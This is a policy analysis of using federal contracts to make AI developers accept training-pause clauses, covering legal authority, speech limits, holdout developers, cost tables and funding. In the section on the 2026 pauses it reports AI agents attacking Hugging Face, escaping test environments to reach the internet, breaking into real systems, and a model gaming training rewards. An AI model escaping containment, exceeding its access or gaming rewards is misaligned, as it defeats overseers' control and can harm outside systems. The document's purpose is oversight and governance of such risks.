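President Biden relied on the same act in September 2021, when he ordered agencies to add a COVID-19 clause to their contracts. Contractors had to follow federal guidance that required most of their staff to get vaccinated. The guidance could cover employees who did no government work but shared a workplace with people who did.

Three appeals courts kept the mandate blocked for the states and others who had challenged it. The Eleventh Circuit reasoned in *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022) that agencies can set standards for the goods and services they buy, but that the act gives the President no general power over public health. The Fifth Circuit said in *Louisiana v. Biden* (2022) that such a far-reaching step needed clearer authority from Congress. The Sixth Circuit also ruled against the government in *Kentucky v. Biden* (2023).

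The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023), accepting that illness among contractors' staff could delay the government's work and raise its costs. Biden ended the mandate the following month, and the court later withdrew its decision because the case was moot. The Supreme Court never decided whether the contractor mandate was lawful.

If the President required a pause clause in every contract with an AI company, challengers would make the argument that succeeded in those three courts. A chatbot subscription is a weak justification for controlling a company's entire research programme. The government would have a better case if it were buying models for military systems and could show that unsafe training might affect the updates it received.

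An agency that negotiates a clause with one developer relies less on the Procurement Act, because it is using its ordinary authority to buy what it needs. But the law on competition for government contracts normally lets agencies include restrictive conditions only as far as their needs, or another law, require. A company that refused the clause and lost the contract could protest that the agency didn't need the clause. The agency should therefore record, before it asks for offers, how pausing training would protect what it is buying.

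The agency could also buy the pause itself, in a contract with no other purpose. It would pay the developer a fee to remain ready to halt, plus a daily rate if it ordered a halt. Because halting would be the work the contract called for, nobody could object that it was unrelated to the purchase. The agency would still need legal authority to buy a pause and money Congress had appropriated for that purpose.

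### Speech and other constitutional limits

Under the unconstitutional-conditions doctrine, the government can't use a benefit to make someone give up a constitutional right. The leading recent example is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had required groups that received money to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, and the Supreme Court struck down that requirement as applied to American groups. The Court explained that the government may decide what its money pays for but may not use the money to control what a group says outside the program.

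A pause clause also affects work outside the program, which raises the question of whether training a model is protected speech. No court seems to have settled this. Developers could cite cases that treat computer code as speech and argue that choosing what a model learns is like editing. The government could reply that it is limiting the use of chips, regardless of what the model outputs.

The government's position is stronger if the clause is neutral about content. A trigger based on unauthorised access to computers would be much safer than one based on a model's political opinions. The clause also shouldn't forbid the developer to criticise an order in public, though it could bar it from disclosing details that would help someone repeat an attack.

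### Rulemaking or negotiation

A standard clause normally has to go through public comment, usually for 60 days. Federal law requires this for a purchasing policy or form that would have a significant effect outside the agency or impose significant costs on contractors, and a clause that could halt a frontier developer's training would surely qualify. Officials can shorten the process in urgent circumstances, but they still have to invite comments.

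Class deviations are faster. Agencies used them in autumn 2021 to start adding the vaccine clause to contracts within weeks of Biden's order. But a deviation only changes the FAR's text, and it can't give the government a power Congress hasn't granted.

The Defense Department could put a pause clause into a single prototype agreement without rulemaking, as soon as the developer accepted it. If the department then demanded the same wording from every AI company, one of them could argue that the department had made a rule without inviting public comment.

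Agencies usually buy AI as ordinary commercial software, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). A pause right would be hard to fit into such a purchase. A prototype agreement is a much better place to start, though it would cover fewer developers.

### The case for and against governing AI through procurement

The first argument for using procurement is that a buyer can ask for safety features before a product exists. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) compares this with legal reviews of weapons, which determine whether the military may use a capability. Procurement can turn legal and policy aims into technical requirements early enough to influence the design. For example, a developer that had signed a pause clause would have a reason to build training systems that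 can stop cleanly and keep reliable records.

The Defense Department is the federal government's biggest buyer of technology, and Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) notes that its requirements can also become de facto rules outside the military. If one developer accepted a pause clause and found it tolerable, others could copy the clause.

Tillipman argues against regulation by contract in *Military AI Policy by Contract: The Limits of Procurement as Governance*, calling it "flexible yet profoundly inadequate". Private deals lack the public debate, democratic accountability and durability of a statute. OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated their February 2026 agreement in a few days, then changed it after a public backlash, and Altman announced the new terms on social media. A pause clause agreed in that way could be removed just as quickly.

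Tillipman also worries about who interprets a contract's terms. OpenAI's agreement defines its limits by reference to laws and policies that the Pentagon itself interprets.

A supporter of pause clauses could answer part of this criticism. Tillipman also complains that remedies are slow, but slow remedies wouldn't delay a halt. Her point about interpretation still applies, because officials could stretch a trigger to punish a company they disliked. The sample clause therefore requires a technical finding from outside the purchasing agency. The Center is still part of the government, so a nervous developer might also ask for a finding from the evaluator. Publishing the clause and reporting each order to Congress would help with accountability.

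The objection about durability is harder to answer, because a clause is useful only if the customer wants to use it. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy for military AI stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A department that believes this is unlikely to ask for a pause clause, and even less likely to issue an order under one. A later administration might disagree, but it could use only the clauses its predecessors had signed.

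An article in Lawfare argues that only legislation can outlast a change of supplier or president, and notes that Congress already regulates military purchasing closely. Congress could require a pause clause in certain AI contracts, which would give the clause clear legal authority and prevent an agency from quietly dropping it. But if Congress were willing to do that, it might prefer to regulate training directly, which would also cover developers that don't sell to the government.

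### Developers that refuse

A developer can decline the contract, and the Defense Department's known awards are too small to make a rich company accept a halt it dislikes. The agency would therefore have to offer something else, perhaps early access to classified threat information, help with testing, or a daily rate high enough to make a halt cheap. It could also limit the clause to rare and serious events, so that the clause would cost a developer little in most years.

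The bigger problem arises if only some developers sign. The most careful developers will probably be the ones that sign, and a stop-work order would hold them back while the others continued. Altman described a similar pressure in the dispute over military uses. According to Tillipman, Altman told employees that at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

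Suppose four developers are within two months of one another and the two leaders sign. If both receive a 90-day order, the other two would overtake them. The most advanced model would then belong to a company that had refused any outside check, which could easily be worse than no pause.

Amodei acknowledges the underlying problem. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, he calls regulation of every US frontier company the most effective method because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, since laws take time. Critics distrust the companies' role in either approach. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and The American Conservative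 argues that the resulting burdens would protect large companies from new competitors. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would exempt most small firms but still cover a newcomer about to reach the frontier.

As in Rosenbacke and colleagues' plan, a pause clause could stay inactive until enough developers had signed. For example, the government might be able to order a halt only after four of the five largest developers had signed. Each would sign separately with the government, which should raise fewer competition-law problems than a deal among the companies. A single refusal would no longer block the plan, but two would. If the fifth developer stayed out, the other four would still have to decide whether they could accept the risk of letting it train alone for 90 days.

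## Pricing and funding a 90-day training pause

Paying a developer to leave a large training cluster idle for 90 days would cost between several hundred million and several billion dollars. Chips account for nearly all of that cost, so the estimate depends mainly on how many chips stop training, what each one costs per hour, and how many the developer can put to other use.

### The cost of idle chips

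The basic way to price a pause is to multiply the number of chips by the hourly price and the length of the pause in hours. Ninety days is 2,160 hours, so at $2 an hour per chip, a pause would cost $432 million for 100,000 chips and $864 million for 200,000.

A rental price of $2 an hour per chip is now too low. By August 2026 the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rented for close to $3 an hour and the newer B200 for about $5.50 to $5.80, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news article citing the data firm Silicon Data. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) puts the median posted price for the newest generation of chips at $5.45 in November, but that group includes chips cheaper than the B200, among them a gaming card. *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its B200 price to $8.50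 on October 1.

The Nebius price is for customers who rent without a long commitment. A frontier developer usually commits for years and probably pays less. A real contract should use what the developer actually pays, which outsiders rarely know.

The table gives a low case with 200 idle staff who each cost $500,000 a year and a high case with 1,000 who each cost $1 million. These staff figures are assumptions.

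| | Low case | High case |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chips | 100,000 H100s at $3.00 an hour | 200,000 B200s at $8.50 an hour |
| Chip rent for 90 days | $648 million | $3,672 million |
| Idle staff | $25 million | $247 million |
| Electricity | Included in rent | $52 million |
| **Total if everything stays idle** | **$673 million** | **$3,971 million** |
| **Total if 70 percent moves to other work after ten days** | **$254 million** | **$1,500 million** |

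Chip rent normally includes electricity. The high case assumes that the developer pays for electricity separately and owes for the full amount it reserved, even if it doesn't use it. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, and $80 per megawatt-hour, electricity adds little more than 1 percent to the bill, so an error in those assumptions would hardly change the total.

Anthropic's accounts provide a rough check on the range in the table. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At that rate, 90 days of this computing would cost about $2.9 billion, which is within the range, although it covers more than a single training cluster.

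The cost of a pause could soon be much larger. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's five biggest computing deals will cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. If training, research and internal use still took two-thirds of the company's computing, halting all of it for 90 days would idle about $17 billion of computing. If an agency negotiated a clause in 2027 and used it in 2029, the price could be badly out of date.

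### Moving the chips to paying customers

The sample clause allows a developer to keep serving customers, so it could use chips from the halted training run to answer their requests. Anthropic runs all its computing as one shared pool, and it states in its filing that customer demand has consistently exceeded what it can supply. In April, its paying customers were running into usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

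If the developer needs ten days to move the work and then finds a use for 70 percent of the chips and staff, the bill falls by more than 60 percent (last row of the table).

The developer might even profit for a while. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion serving customers, or about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar spent. If extra customers were equally profitable, serving them on a sixth of the cluster would cover the rent on the whole cluster.

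But extra customers might be harder to find. Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for its products is nearing saturation. A developer whose customers had all the computing they wanted couldn't sell the capacity of another 100,000 chips at any reasonable price. The contract should therefore pay only for chips that stay idle, and let the evaluator check the number.

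Researchers are probably easier to redeploy than chips. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to work such as security and monitoring, and began moving more than 100 other employees, while it delayed its next model in late 2026. If a halted developer did the same, the government would owe little for idle staff.

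### Lost revenue and lost lead

None of these figures includes the sales a developer loses because its next model arrives late. Understanding AI puts Anthropic's revenue at $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $16.8 billion in the third. If new models produced all of that growth and a halt had delayed it by three months, the company would have lost $5.2 billion in the third quarter alone, more than the high case for idle costs. The true loss would probably be smaller, because growth also comes from other sources, such as additional computing. Measuring it would require guessing how well an unfinished model would have sold.

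The cost of losing a lead is even harder to estimate. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes a passage in which Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A 90-day pause would be about twice as long. If the pause led investors to value a $1 trillion company 2 percent lower, its shareholders would lose $20 billion, about five times the high case.

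The existing stop-work clause covers neither loss, and a pause clause shouldn't either. If it did, the government would have to rely heavily on the developer's own forecasts, and it would pay the most to the company that was furthest ahead.

### Where the money could come from

A federal agency can spend only money that Congress has provided. Congress normally sets the purpose of each appropriation, the amount, and the deadline for committing the money. Defense research money, for example, is usually available for new commitments for two years. An agency that ordered a pause would need money that met all three conditions on the day of the order.

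The Antideficiency Act enforces these limits. It forbids officials to commit more than an appropriation contains, or to commit money before Congress provides it, unless another law allows this. An official who knowingly breaks the act can go to prison. A contract therefore can't promise to pay "all costs of any halt", which could exceed the money available. Congress has allowed some open-ended promises, for instance to cover accidents in nuclear and other unusually hazardous work, but these exceptions were not meant to cover the cost of idle chips.

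A capped promise is much safer than an open-ended one. If the clause limited the payment to $7.5 million a day and the halt to 90 days, the government would owe at most $675 million. This would be a contingent liability, a debt that arises only if a particular event happens, in this case the agency's own order. The right to order a halt would therefore be like an option that costs nothing until the agency uses it. The agency wouldn't necessarily have to set aside the full amount when it signed the contract, but the contracting officer couldn't lawfully issue the order unless the money was available at that time.

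Many cost-reimbursement contracts are funded in instalments under the FAR's limitation-of-funds clause, which also limits what the government owes to the amount it has put into the contract so far. The contractor must warn the agency when it expects its costs to pass 75 percent of that amount within the next 60 days, and it doesn't have to incur costs above the full amount. A change order doesn't raise the limit unless it says so.

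OpenAI's 2025 defence award began with just under $2 million committed. The award is outside the FAR, but if it had a similar limit, the money would run out after about six hours of a halt at the low-case rate. OpenAI could then argue that it had no duty to keep its chips idle at its own expense.

The Defense Department's research budget is easily large enough to fund a pause, but Congress divides it among specific programs. Moving a large sum between programs normally requires approval from congressional committees, which can take weeks or months. A new appropriation would probably take longer. The committees might also object that paying a company not to train a model isn't research.

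Congress could avoid these delays by creating a pause fund with no expiry date. The government's Conservation Reserve Program already pays farmers yearly rent to keep land out of production. Unlike that program, a pause fund might go unused for years, so Congress could be tempted to spend the money on something else.

The Judgment Fund pays only at the end of a dispute, so it can't cover ordinary invoices during a pause. It is a permanent appropriation, with no overall limit, for court judgments, board awards and many settlements against the government. For claims under the Contract Disputes Act, the agency has to repay the fund. An official who ordered a halt without money for it, expecting the fund to pay, would risk breaking the Antideficiency Act.

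| Source of money | Could an agency order a pause that day? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Money committed in the contract at signing | Yes, up to that amount | Ties up money the agency may never need |
| A dedicated fund with no expiry date | Yes | Congress must create it first |
| The agency's existing research budget | Perhaps, for a short halt | Limits on purpose and on moving money |
| A new appropriation | No | Congress would take too long |
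| The Judgment Fund | No | Pays only after a judgment, award or settlement |

Without a dedicated fund, the agency could commit enough money at signing to cover the first 30 days, about $224 million in the low case and $1.3 billion in the high case. If the pause looked likely to last longer, the agency would have those 30 days to find the rest. The developer would have better protection than USAID's contractors had in 2025, though officials could still be slow to release the money.

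### The unpaid pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their training in 2026 at their own expense.

| Developer | When | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Until August 28 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | More than two weeks |
| Anthropic | Around August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks |
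| OpenAI | September 20 to October 1 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
| Anthropic | November to at least January | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's summer pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company needed time to secure its research systems and expand its monitoring. The company also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. The paper describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure.

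The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped their test environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used, then resumed training.

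Anthropic's pause around August came after its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it used the time to build a monitor that detects when a model tries to escape its training environment. It also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted this delay.

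Each company chose its own terms. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI continued smaller training runs during its summer pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted its large run once it had put in place security requirements it had written itself. Outsiders had a limited role. In October, METR and the research group Redwood reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during an earlier review, and said they hadn't verified the company's repairs.

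Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research during its delay, which will make up for some of the lost time. It will decide in January whether it has made enough progress to begin pretraining. It has also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days.

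A developer that sets its own terms for a pause can also change them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic still insisted it didn't need to slow down because its safety measures were good enough. By the end of that month, it had disclosed its own partial pause.

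These pauses are good evidence that developers will stop some training for two to six weeks without compensation. They are much weaker evidence about whether a developer would accept a 90-day order, since neither company stopped all its training and both could resume whenever they liked.

### Whether the government should pay

The strongest reason to pay developers is that they have to agree to the clause. But for a rich developer, the money may not be decisive. The low-case bill is about 4 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and the high-case bill is about 24 percent. Anthropic could cover the low-case bill without much trouble, so its fear of falling behind would probably matter more. A small developer with little revenue might not survive a halt without payment.

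Payment could also get a company to halt training faster, but only if the company trusts the government to pay. Money already committed in the contract would reassure it much more than a right to file a claim.

Whether payment is fair depends on why the government ordered the halt. If officials stopped a developer as a precaution because a rival's model had escaped, the developer would bear a cost for everyone's benefit and have a good claim to compensation. The claim is much weaker if the developer's own agents broke into a hospital's servers. Regulators don't normally pay a factory to close while it repairs a dangerous boiler. Most triggers in the sample clause are incidents at the developer itself, so fairness alone doesn't justify paying the full cost in those cases.

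Payment could also discourage the voluntary pauses that already happen. OpenAI paused for two weeks at its own expense after the Hugging Face attack. If it had already signed a pause clause, it could have waited for an order and billed the government about $105 million at the low-case rate.

A developer might welcome a paid halt if its training was going badly. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model because the model had begun finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. A developer with a much worse problem of this kind might need weeks to repair its training system anyway, and the government would pay for that time if the developer could find a trigger to report.

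Developers could also inflate their claims. Google designs its own AI chips, so a claim based on market rents could greatly exceed what the idle chips cost it. A developer might also try to include the cost of fixing the fault that led to the halt. Those repairs can be expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. But a developer should have to pay for safe systems whether or not the government orders a halt.

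Linking the daily rate to a market index might not solve the problem. Silicon Data's figures show B200 rents rising roughly 15 percent between January and August 2026. Another data firm, Ornn Data, had them up 120 percent by late October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The later date may explain part of the gap, but the choice of index could still change the bill greatly. Paying the developer's documented costs up to a fixed daily limit would be safer.

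A reasonable compromise would be to leave the first two weeks unpaid, since OpenAI has already absorbed a pause of that length. After that, the government would pay for chips and staff that the developer couldn't move to other work, but not for repairs, lost sales or a lost lead. Under the cost table's assumptions, a full 90-day halt would cost about $170 million in the low case and $1 billion in the high case. These terms would encourage the developer to redeploy its chips quickly and give it little reason to invite an order.

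An unpaid period could tempt officials to order short halts too readily, so the developer might reasonably ask for a limit of one halt a year. If the clause took effect only once four developers had signed, the government would need enough money to halt all four at once, which under this compromise would be about $680 million to $4 billion.
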